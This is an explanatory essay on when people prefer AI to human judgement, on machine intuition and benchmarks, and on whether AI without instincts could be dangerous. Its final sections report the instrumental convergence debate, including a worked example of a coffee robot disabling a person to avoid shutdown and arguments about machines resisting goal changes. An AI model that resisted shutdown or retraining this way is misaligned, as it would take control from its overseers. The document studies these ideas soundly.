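People preferred AI only in the first row, as the team predicted. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives sales forecasting as an example of that row. It lists skin cancer diagnosis and film recommendations as tasks that AI does well but for which people want personal treatment. People can also differ on how personal a task is. A recruiter may regard sorting job applications as impersonal, while the applicant regards it as deeply personal.

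The rule works on average but is a rough guide to any single case. Results in the first row had a standard deviation of 0.31. If they follow a bell curve, people would prefer a human in about one in five situations where the rule predicts they would prefer AI.

The supplement reports that neither the logical reasoning nor the emotion a decision involves, as rated by thirteen coders, predicted where people would prefer AI. This is surprising if people picture AI as a brilliant reasoner without feelings, because they should then prefer it for logical tasks and avoid it for emotional ones. Perceived capability mattered much more than emotion, which made almost no difference. Where AI seemed more capable than people, the average preference for AI was 0.07 for less emotional tasks and 0.18 for more emotional ones. Where it seemed less capable, the averages were −0.53 and −0.50.

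This is evidence against the idea that people want machines kept out of anything emotional, but it doesn't refute it. Coders may have rated AI as less capable at therapy because they think it can't feel, in which case the capability rating already reflects that belief. MIT Sloan also describes the personalization rating as covering tasks that need "human sensitivity", which could mean feeling, intuition or both. The test of logical reasoning was also weak, since only 51 of its 414 results came from tasks that coders rated low on logic.

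All the pooled articles date from 2000 to 2022, so few if any participants had used ChatGPT. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), another meta-analysis, covers two decades of experiments with consumers, including more recent ones. Across 440 results from 76,142 people, it found an average of *d* = −0.21, a slight preference for humans. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a human would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of AI about 56 times in 100. The preference was close to zero in the most recent years and smaller in more realistic studies.

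The two meta-analyses disagree about robots. MIT reports that people appreciate robots more than algorithms without a body, whereas *Not all AI is created equal* found the most negative reactions to robots. *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?* also cites evidence of stronger bias against machines with a body. The two meta-analyses pooled different studies, and people may react differently to a robot that carries plates than to one that drives a car. It is therefore still unclear whether having a body makes a machine more or less welcome.

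### What people say in polls

In experiments, people usually react to a human and a machine doing the same job. When pollsters ask what people think should be allowed, the answers are much less favourable to AI. In a Johns Hopkins University poll of 2,122 US adults in April and May 2026, 67% trusted AI to look up facts, but 81% had little or no trust in it to decide a court case.

Most also wanted a legal right to deal with a person. Newswav's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* reports that 79% wanted this right for medical and mental health care, 76% for legal proceedings, 74% for education and essential services, and about 73% for government. Supporters of both main parties wanted it, and so did people who use AI daily. The daily users' support surprised the researchers, because this group is otherwise much more enthusiastic about AI. The Daily Caller News Foundation reports that 80%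 of skilled daily users felt optimistic about AI, compared with 24% of people who had tried it only a few times.

A right to a human would let people opt out of dealing with AI without banning it, so someone who supports the right might still choose the machine on most days. The poll also doesn't show why people distrust AI in court. Deciding a case has higher stakes than looking up a fact, requires weighing conflicting testimony, and requires someone to answer for the result. A respondent could have any of these differences in mind without thinking about feelings or intuition.

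Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came closer to separating doubts about ability from other objections. It asked Americans who should read medical scans if AI were *proven* more accurate than people. Only 3% wanted AI alone and 14% a human alone, while 81% wanted both. So 84% would accept AI's involvement, but 95% would still want a human involved. Some of that 95% may not have believed the premise. The others want a human for a reason other than accuracy, or think two readers are better than one.

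Americans are less open to AI in decisions about who gets what. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey on hiring, loans, college admissions, parole and medical priority. Fewer than one in ten would let AI decide any of these alone, and between 45% and 54% wanted no AI involved. The survey used a weighted, non-random online sample, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

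People do not always act on these preferences. In a poll of 1,007 adults, the Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026) found that 42% were open to AI as part of their health care, down from 52% in 2024. Yet 51% had relied on AI for an important health decision without consulting a medical professional, although another version of the announcement applies this figure only to AI users. Everett, Claessens and colleagues distinguish trust from trusting behaviour in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*. A person can distrust a chatbot and still ask it about a rash because the alternative is to wait a week for an appointment. People may also object less to a machine they chose to consult than to one that a hospital chose for them.

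### Stanislav Petrov's gut feeling

People who want humans kept in charge of grave decisions often cite Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces. On the night of 26 September 1983, he was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system warned that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations were tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov had to assess the warning for his superiors, who would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. He correctly told them it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as missile launches.

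Petrov told the Washington Post in 1999 that he had "a funny feeling in my gut", but he also gave reasons. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, he knew that the system was new and unreliable, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Nobody can now tell how much of his judgement was intuition and how much was deliberation under pressure. His judgement also doesn't fully meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting an intuition. As an engineer who knew the system well, he may have had a trained sense of when it was malfunctioning, but he couldn't have learned from experience what a real nuclear missile attack looks like, because none had ever occurred.

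His reasoning can also be written as a calculation. Suppose that a false alarm was ten times as likely that night as a real attack, and that a real attack would start with as few as five missiles only one time in 20. If false alarms always show just a few missiles, the odds in favour of a false alarm are 10 × 20 = 200 to 1. These numbers are invented, but a computer given realistic ones could do the same calculation. Petrov's knowledge of how wars start may have protected the world, and the warning system had not been built to use that knowledge.

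Petrov's success proves that a person can catch a dangerous error by an automated system, but not how often people will. An officer who dismissed every warning out of laziness would also have been right that night, and would have been wrong in a real attack. To know whether Petrov's judgement was reliable, we would need to see how he responded to many alarms, some of them real. The historical record is also biased towards successes, because if an officer had trusted a false alarm and started a nuclear war, few people would have survived to cite the case.

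Human judgement has failed in similar conditions. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but some of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Neither this case nor Petrov's is enough to show whether people or machines should make such decisions.

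### How often does human judgement go wrong?

Better evidence comes from studies that compare people and formulas on many cases. *Algorithm, expert, or both?* notes that algorithmic systems often surpass human judgement, even with simple methods. In a meta-analysis published in 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour, such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. The studies compared professionals' predictions with those from a formula or table that always combined the facts in the same way. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the professionals were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

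Professionals do worse than formulas partly because they are inconsistent. The same doctor may judge the same case differently on Monday and on Friday, whereas a formula gives the same answer each time. These results show that years of experience don't guarantee accuracy, but they cover judgement in general, including careful deliberation, so they don't measure the errors of intuition alone.

The psychologist Paul Meehl, who began this line of research in the 1950s, also described when a person should overrule a formula. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, as he does every week, but an observer knows he has just broken his leg, the observer should ignore the formula. Patients who fear that medical AI will overlook what is unique about them are worried that it will miss this kind of fact. Petrov knew such a fact, that a real attack would be much larger. But people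 also see exceptions where there are none, and every mistaken exception makes them less accurate than the formula they overruled.

The most popular answer in the Quinnipiac poll was to have AI and a human work together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were the better judges and worsen them when AI was. In the poll's scenario, AI reads scans more accurately than doctors do, so the 81% who want both may be asking for slightly worse diagnoses. They might accept that in order to have a doctor who can explain the result and answer for it if it is wrong.

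## Do current AI systems lack intuition?

If intuition means recognising a situation from patterns learned earlier, as Herbert Simon thought, current AI systems have something very like it. But they acquire it differently from people, and it often fails where people don't expect.

### How a neural network reaches an answer

A neural network can be used to judge from a photograph whether a mole is cancerous. It receives the photograph as a list of numbers that describe the colour of each pixel. It multiplies these by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through many more layers that do much the same. The last layer produces a single number, such as 0.92, which is the estimated probability of cancer.

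The weights start out random, so the first estimates are useless. During training, a computer compares each estimate with the correct diagnosis and changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many thousands of photographs, the estimates can be very good, although no programmer has written a rule about what a cancerous mole looks like.

Large language models learn in a similar way from text. Their developers train a network to estimate which word, or part of a word, comes next. To answer a question, the program picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats. Suppose the taxpayer's friend writes, "No, it's fine, have fun without me." Novels and advice columns contain many such sentences, often followed by signs that the speaker was hurt. A model that has learned this pattern can suggest that the friend is upset, whether or not it feels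 anything.

This resembles Simon's account, in which a cue brings back something learned from earlier cases. The network answers without writing out steps, and even its developers usually can't say exactly why it gave a particular answer, just as the neonatal nurses could not at first explain their suspicions. But Simon thought of a chess master's memory as a store of separate patterns, while a network spreads what it has learned across all its weights. This difference matters for studying how the network works, but much less for judging whether it can spot a tumour at a glance.

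### No body and no practice

The nurses had handled babies, watched some of them fall ill and found out afterwards whether their suspicions were right. A language model has no body and has done none of this. It learns mostly from what people have written or recorded, so it can't learn a cue that nobody recorded. A model trained only on the medical literature would have missed the nurses' unpublished warning signs. Most models also don't learn from their mistakes at work as a nurse does, because their weights stay fixed once people start using them.

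Dreyfus would have expected a machine without a body to have trouble telling what matters. Language models are evidence against the strong form of this claim, because they can usually tell what matters in an everyday question, such as why a friend won't come to a party. But people with bodies wrote the text the models were trained on, so the models may have learned from it a sense of what matters that they could not have developed alone.

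Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting an intuition are a better guide to a network's quick answers than whether it has a body. An answer deserves trust if the training data contained reliable cues and enough examples to learn them. Photographs of moles with confirmed diagnoses can meet both conditions. Old share prices probably don't contain reliable cues, yet a language model may predict next week's price as fluently as it gives the boiling point of water, so fluency doesn't show whether an answer rests on skill, as is also true of human hunches.

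### What step-by-step reasoning adds

A model that answers immediately cannot check its work first. In 2022 researchers found that language models solve more problems if they write out intermediate steps. Developers have since built "reasoning models", which they train on problems with checkable answers to reinforce the patterns of reasoning that lead to correct answers. Asked for 17 times 24, such a model might write that 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68, then add them to get 408. Each step is easy, and the written text keeps the results available for later steps.

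The same network still picks every word, so the model deliberates by taking many quick steps like those it used before. Language models were good at fast pattern recognition for years before they became reliable at reasoning, the opposite of what the popular picture suggests.

Evidence that the steps add a new ability comes from ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds on average. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the latest models without a reasoning stage still did poorly on these puzzles in March 2026. Claude Opus 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scored 97.5% that July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows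 past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

Part of this progress may come from training on similar puzzles. The foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' usual number code for colours, in which 3 means green, although nobody had told it the code. Its training data presumably included these puzzles or others like them.

The foundation argues that reasoning models work well only if the underlying model knows enough about a subject and the subject offers exact feedback on which answers are right. Kahneman and Klein set similar conditions for human intuition. The foundation adds that human reasoning does not depend on knowledge of a subject in this way. That is probably too strong, since a brilliant lawyer may reason badly about engineering, but people do seem to need far less preparation for an unfamiliar problem than these models do.

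### Do AI systems make intuitive mistakes?

If language models work partly by quick association, they should fall for puzzles like the bat and ball. Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski tested this in 2023 on several generations of OpenAI's models and on 500 people. *Early AI models exhibit human-like errors but ChatGPT-4 outperforms humans* (Dolan, 2024) gives one of their puzzles, which replaces the bat and ball with a potato and a camera and changes the prices. Another question was where whales have their gills, although whales have no gills.

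Earlier models often gave the tempting answer, as people do. ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 usually avoided it, often by working through the problem in steps. They still did better than people when the researchers kept them from writing out steps, which suggests that their quick answers had improved too.

The researchers warned that the newer models might have seen such puzzles in training. This is a serious objection to the claim that the models can reason, but a weaker one to the claim that they have intuition, because a chess master who recognises a position has also seen something like it before. A model's skill depends on how far its recognition extends. If it can spot the trap in any story about prices, it has a small skill that it would lack if it had only memorised the bat-and-ball puzzle.

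### A guessing game

More recent research tests how models predict other players. In a guessing game that economists have studied since the 1990s, each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fraction of the average, such as two thirds. A player who thinks the others will guess at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33. If everyone reasons that far, 22 is a better pick, then 15, and so on. In game theory's standard solution, everyone picks 0, because no player could then gain by switching.

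In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models play 16 versions of this game from earlier experiments with people, and collected 50 answers from each model in each version. They reported human averages for six versions, which allows 30 comparisons. In 27 of these, the model's average was significantly lower than the human one, so the models were usually closer to the game-theoretic answer than people were. In two of the other three, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini guessed slightly higher than an audience at game theory conferences had.

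A lower guess isn't necessarily a better one. Against ordinary students, the best guess depends on how students really play. If one model joins 17 students who guess as people did in the original experiment, the best guess *x* satisfies

*x* = fraction × (17 × student average + *x*) / 18.

This gives about 13 when the target is half the average and about 24 when it is two thirds. The table compares these numbers with the average guesses.

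| | Half of the average | Two thirds of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 27.05 | 36.73 |
| Best guess against those students | 13 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.72 | 16.22 |
| GPT-4o | 20.42 | 22.01 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.58 | 22.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.17 | 14.86 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.00 | 2.80 |

Llama came closest to game theory's prediction and was the furthest of the five models from the best guess in both versions. This fits the popular picture of a machine that calculates perfectly but misjudges people. Claude in one version and the two GPT models in the other came very close to the best guess, as a person with a good feel for how students think might. However, each model was told that it had the same skills and intelligence as its opponents, so it may have been imitating a student instead of trying to beat one.

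All five models also adjusted to their opponents. They guessed lower against people who score well on puzzles like the bat and ball than against people who score badly, and higher against angry people than against calm ones. The earlier experiments had found the same differences among real players. So the models had learned something about how people think and how anger affects them, presumably from human writing.

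Yet the models missed a simple fact about the two-player game, that picking 0 always wins or ties. The average of two numbers is their midpoint, so two thirds of it is closer to the lower number. Against first-year students, the models' average choices ranged from about 19 to 26. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI*, reports that none of the models' explanations correctly identified 0 as the choice that can't lose. Most people miss it too. Only 10% of the students in the original experiment picked 0, and even at conferences on decision-making, only 37% of the audience did.

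Models can also reason less deeply than people. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024) used a game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 units of money and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly one unit less than the other gets a bonus of 20. Asking for 19 is one step of reasoning ahead of an opponent who asks for 20, and asking for 17 is three steps ahead. People typically go three steps, but the models went only about one. The two-thirds guessing game is much more famous, so models may do well at it partly because their training data includes discussions of it. Wording also affects models' answers. When Alekseenko's team rephrased the two-thirds game with synonyms, GPT-4o mini's average guess rose from about 22 to about 34.

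All these models are from 2025 or earlier, so their results are a poor guide to the strongest systems of late 2026. *BehaviorBench* (2026) includes a version of the guessing game in which models play against recorded human guesses. That is a better test of whether a model understands people than how close its guess is to 0.

People may expect too much rationality from machines. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), participants in a number-picking game chose lower numbers against two chatbots than against other people, and some said this was because of the chatbots' reasoning ability. Both chatbots, early versions of ChatGPT and Claude, had picked 50. This mistake didn't hurt the participants, because any number below 50 would have beaten that pair.

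### Puzzles without instructions

People often learn how a new phone or game works by trying things out. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests whether machines can do this. It consists of simple games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains what these actions do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

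The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but not that every person can. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

The score also depends on how efficiently a model plays. For each level a model finishes, the foundation divides the number of moves people needed by the number the model needed, then squares the result. If people need 10 moves and the model needs 100, the model gets (10/100)² = 1% for that level. Later levels count for more, so a model that finished only the first of five levels in every game, as efficiently as people, would score about 7%. The best model in March, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, so it must have failed most games almost immediately or wasted many moves.

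By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held the record with 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard test set-up, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% in a second set-up that lets a model keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still gave both figures in late October.

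TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% come from different set-ups, though many reports compare them directly. On the standard set-up, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months.

Astra also needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels in the second set-up, even though the comparison left out people who never finished the level. So a machine can now pick up an unfamiliar game without instructions.

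It is harder to say whether Astra did this by intuition. Its notes look like deliberation. It turned each game into logical rules and wrote plans in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". But it still scored 96.7% in the second set-up with its reasoning effort set to "none", so it may not need long deliberation before each move. Even then it could reuse earlier work, so this is weak evidence that it recognised solutions at a glance.

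A program can also solve many of these levels without intuition or insight. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes one that learns nothing in advance and systematically tracks which screens it has reached and which moves it has tried. It typically solved 30 of the 52 levels in an early version of the test, far more than the language models of the time. The official score penalises this approach because it wastes moves.

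Developers may also have trained their newer models on similar games. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On a private set of interactive puzzles called Witness, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It did very well on a puzzle with common mechanics but worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results are consistent with training on similar games but don't prove it. Astra would need the same check.

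The test leaves out most of what people mean by intuition. Players take turns, so nobody has to react quickly. There are no faces or voices to read, and twenty minutes with a game is too short to build the skill that nurses and fire commanders acquire over years. ARC Prize says the games are closed-ended and predictable, unlike the real world, and that Astra's result doesn't make it a general intelligence.

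### What people conclude from one answer

Sol's low score in July surprised OpenAI, according to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), because the same model had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics but did badly at games that ordinary people can finish. Part of the cause was that the test set-up discarded the model's reasoning after every move. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol reached 38.3% with two settings that kept or summarised earlier work. (That is nearly five times 7.8%, so "tripled" must refer to a different starting score.) Someone who had seen only the games would have badly underestimated the model's mathematical ability.

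People usually have to judge an AI system from a few answers, and they tend to judge it as they would a person. MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* gives the example of a friend who corrects everyone's grammar. You would probably expect that friend to write good sentences too, and you would probably be right.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such judgements about AI. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. For most random pairs of questions, they changed nothing. They were more likely to revise after a wrong answer than after a right one, though the researchers caution that this doesn't hold for every pair. In one example, a right answer to a basic question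 about colour did little to change what people expected on a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer made them more likely to revise.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT 3.5 and to people. ChatGPT got 82% right and people 67%, but the problems people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT than the others. Other participants then predicted how ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would do. They expected ChatGPT to do worse on the problems that are hard for people, though this expectation was about half as strong as it was for a person. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

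With people this reasoning is sensible. Suppose that half of all students are strong and half are weak. Strong students get 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones right, while weak students get 50% and 5%. Before seeing any work, you should give a student a (60% + 5%) / 2 = 32.5% chance on a hard problem. If the student then fails an easy one, weak is ten times as likely as strong, because weak students fail easy problems 50% of the time and strong students only 5%. The chance of success on a hard problem drops to

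(1/11 × 60%) + (10/11 × 5%) ≈ 10%.

The same calculation misleads when the helper is an AI system whose mistakes don't follow human difficulty. For another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux chose one set of problems on which people succeeded 78% of the time and another on which they succeeded 23% of the time. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both. If a firm has 100 problems of each kind, it can expect these numbers of correct answers:

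| Who does the work | Easy problems | Hard problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 78 | 23 | 101 |
| AI does everything | 66 | 66 | 132 |
| People do the easy ones, AI the hard ones | 78 | 66 | 144 |

A manager who bans the AI after seeing it fail an easy problem loses 43 correct answers compared with the best arrangement, while one who gives it everything after seeing it solve a hard problem loses 12. Banning the AI is the worse choice here, but giving it everything could easily be worse if the success rates were different or some mistakes were dangerous.

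Vafa and colleagues found signs that trusting a model too much can be dangerous. They used their survey data to simulate users who rely on a model only when they are sure enough that it will be right. GPT-4 did best for users who needed to be only 50% sure, but it did slightly worse than seven less capable models for users who needed to be 99% sure, because its good answers made them confident about questions it then got wrong.

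Mistakes that no person would make especially damage trust. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents failed answers from a real chatbot that gives parenting advice. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is useless but understandable, whereas advice on baby food seems absurd. Of the parents who saw the more absurd kind of failure, 39% asked for a link to the chatbot afterwards, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable kind. Yet other parents had rated both kinds equally useless, and the chatbot answered most questions very well.

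The popular picture of AI as brilliant but lacking common sense doesn't seem to prevent this error, though someone who believes it shouldn't be shocked when a machine fails an easy question. People seem to switch between that picture and treating the machine as a person. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people's predictions of GPT-4o's choices were closer to what people choose than to what GPT-4o chose.

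How an AI is presented affects how much people rely on it. In one experiment with easy and hard problems, participants made 60 practice decisions about whether to rely on a person or the AI, and saw the result each time. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up giving it all the work, and 55% found the best arrangement. When the same AI was presented as a plain "black box", 15% gave it all the work and 73% found the best arrangement.

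## Can a machine without instincts be dangerous?

Intuition affects how well a machine does its job, while instinct seems to matter for whether it might act against the people who use it, because in animals the urge to survive is an instinct. Someone who pictures AI as having neither instincts nor feelings can conclude either that it might act against people or that it wouldn't.

The argument for calm is that AI has no inborn drives, so it has no wish to survive or to dominate anyone and is safe unless a person misuses it. The argument for worry is that AI also lacks feelings, so it has no compassion or guilt to hold it back from doing harm.

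The argument for calm rests on the unstated premise that only an instinct could lead a machine to protect itself or seek power. The argument for worry has two unstated premises, that only feeling can restrain a machine and that the machine is doing something that needs restraint. The second does not hold for a pocket calculator, which nobody fears even though it has no compassion.

### The argument for calm

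In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that intelligent machines would not necessarily want power. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and says the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes. In his view, despots want power because natural selection shaped the brains of one species of primate, and people who expect clever robots to overthrow their masters are projecting the psychology of an alpha male onto intelligence in general. He finds it telling that few of them imagine AI developing along female lines, able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate.

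In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that intelligence is like horns, which can help an animal dominate others but don't make it want to. Natural selection gave animals survival instincts. AI systems never went through it, so they had no need to evolve such instincts, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Zador and LeCun did expect AI to cause harm through weapons and lost jobs, but not by deciding to take over.

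They also mention orangutans, which are highly intelligent but live largely alone, and whose females don't seek dominance. This is good evidence that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, but it tells us nothing about the wish to survive, since an orangutan that doesn't seek dominance will still flee from a tiger. The argument for staying calm about AI works only if machines lack both wishes.

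Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety disputes the claim about natural selection, arguing that AI systems already undergo a form of it because companies compete ruthlessly in the market. The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues against this in a recorded talk, *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* Even if Hendrycks is right, customers may not favour the traits that nature favours. Dog breeders, for example, have selected animals for many generations, often for tameness. But customers might favour systems that finish a job no matter what gets in the way, which would be less reassuring.

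Pinker also saw less reason to worry because he thought AI was progressing slowly enough for engineers to add safeguards as they went, as they did with table saws. That argument looks much weaker after the rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores in 2026, but his point about goals doesn't depend on the speed of progress.

### A robot that fetches coffee

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that a machine can resist being turned off without having any survival instinct. His example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess well. It can't play if someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to stop them. It also has reasons to copy itself onto other machines and to acquire resources. Nobody needs to program any of this into the robot, because it follows from having a goal and being able to work out how to reach it.

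An ordinary chess program does none of this because it considers only legal chess moves, and none of them affects the power supply. Omohundro's argument applies to a machine that can act in the world and predict what would happen if someone unplugged it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He distinguishes final goals, which an agent values for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it achieve something else. His "instrumental convergence thesis" is that some instrumental goals, including survival, are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

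Bostrom and Pinker both think that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, and that a machine need not value its own survival. But Pinker thinks self-protection would have to be an additional goal, whereas Bostrom thinks the machine's existing goal, however harmless, already gives it a reason to protect itself.

Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", but Bostrom thinks the word is misleading because it suggests an urge that the machine feels and might resist. He points out that people fill out their tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with what they care about, and nobody would say they have a "drive" to do it.

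The best-known example is a coffee-fetching robot described by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who says "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The robot has a goal only in the sense that it picks whichever action has the highest expected score. Suppose it scores 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 for failing, and nothing else affects the score. There is a 1% chance that a person will switch it off on the way, and it has a button that would disable that person first.

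1. If the robot ignores the button, its expected score is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99.
2. If it presses the button, nobody can switch it off, so its expected score is 1.
3. Since 1 is more than 0.99, it presses the button.

Reducing the risk to one in a million doesn't help, because 1 is still more than 0.999999. The robot doesn't fear death or hate the person. If the argument for calm tacitly assumes that only an instinct could make a machine protect itself, this example refutes that assumption.

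Machines have also learned to avoid "death" in practice. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) cites a study of programs that learned to play games out of curiosity, by seeking out whatever was unfamiliar. They avoided dying even when death only sent them back to the beginning, because the beginning had become familiar.

### How far does the coffee argument go?

Russell, LeCun and Zador argued about the robot on Facebook in 2019, in an exchange that *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. Most of their disagreement comes down to two numbers that are zero in Russell's example. One is the risk that attacking the person will backfire, which we can call *q*. The other is a penalty for harming her, *h*, measured in cups of coffee. If *p* is the chance that she switches the robot off, the robot presses the button only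 if

1 − *q* − *h* > 1 − *p*, or in other words *p* > *q* + *h*.

Zador argued that *q*, the chance that retaliation would make the robot fail, is large. People would retaliate against a robot that attacked them, and might build other robots to protect themselves. If the chance of being switched off is 1% and *q* is 5%, the robot does better to leave the person alone. This is a good reason not to expect violence from a weak machine, but *q* shrinks as machines become more capable. Zador replied that an all-powerful robot could choose gentler methods, such as putting a forcefield around its off-switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

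LeCun argued that engineers would make *h* large. He thought one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and he compared doing so to building a car without brakes. If the robot's penalty for harming a person equals that for losing 1,000 cups of coffee, it will never press the button to save one cup.

The difficulty is that engineers must anticipate what to penalise. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, mentions a program that learned to put a bucket over its head because researchers rewarded it for minimising the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see. Russell's example was Facebook, which had once chosen what to show people by maximising clicks. LeCun replied that the company had noticed the bad effects and changed the goal, as people change laws. Russell thought this proved his point, since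 a large company had put the wrong goal into a very powerful system.

People can correct a machine's goal later only if the machine lets them. Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to protect its goals as well as its existence. If engineers reprogram the coffee robot to make tea, it will deliver less coffee, so its current goal gives it a reason to stop them. LeCun, by contrast, expected machines to be much easier to correct than people because engineers can modify them directly. This is true when the machine has no way to interfere, but most of the dispute is about machines that could resist being modified.

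LeCun also argued that the robot has no reason to stay switched on once it has delivered the coffee. This is right for a single errand, but not for a robot that must keep an office supplied with coffee indefinitely. He added that instrumental goals influence behaviour much less than built-in ones do. Bostrom's tax example suggests otherwise, since many people file a tax return every year without feeling any urge to do so.

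Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, suggested in the same exchange that the two sides might differ mainly in how much risk they accept. LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance that people can give machines the right goals, while Russell might not. In the later *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, TurnTrout often sides with Russell and Bengio but warns that the exchange is confused enough to disorient a newcomer.

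Philosophers have since questioned how much the argument predicts. Thorstad's main objection is that an agent won't always use a means that would serve its goals. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An argument that AI threatens humanity must show that machines would pursue power even if doing so permanently disempowered everyone, and he thinks the leading arguments fail to show this. A critic quoted in *The Veto Variable* (2026) goes further and concludes that we should give no better than even odds that a superintelligent agent's choices will promote its own survival.

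In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but shows that it is often impossible to say which of two options gives more power without knowing the agent's goals. A choice between money and information may be one example. The argument is more predictive for agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, so it may be of little use for predicting what a coffee robot would do, but more useful for the kind of machine that Bostrom worries about.

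The rule that any goal favours survival also has exceptions. Conitzer considers giving an AI system the main goal of being shut down, with useful work as its second choice. A system too weak to reach the off-switch would do the work, while a dangerously capable one would shut itself down. Conitzer lists many ways this could fail. For instance, the system might first make drastic changes to the world to ensure that its shutdown succeeds. But his proposal shows that self-preservation depends on the goal.

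### Can a machine show restraint without compassion?

Omohundro's chess robot illustrates the argument for worry. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he compares it to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on his Self-Aware Systems website, adds that if a roboticist keeps trying to unplug the robot, it has a reason to kill him, because its goal gives no negative weight to murder.

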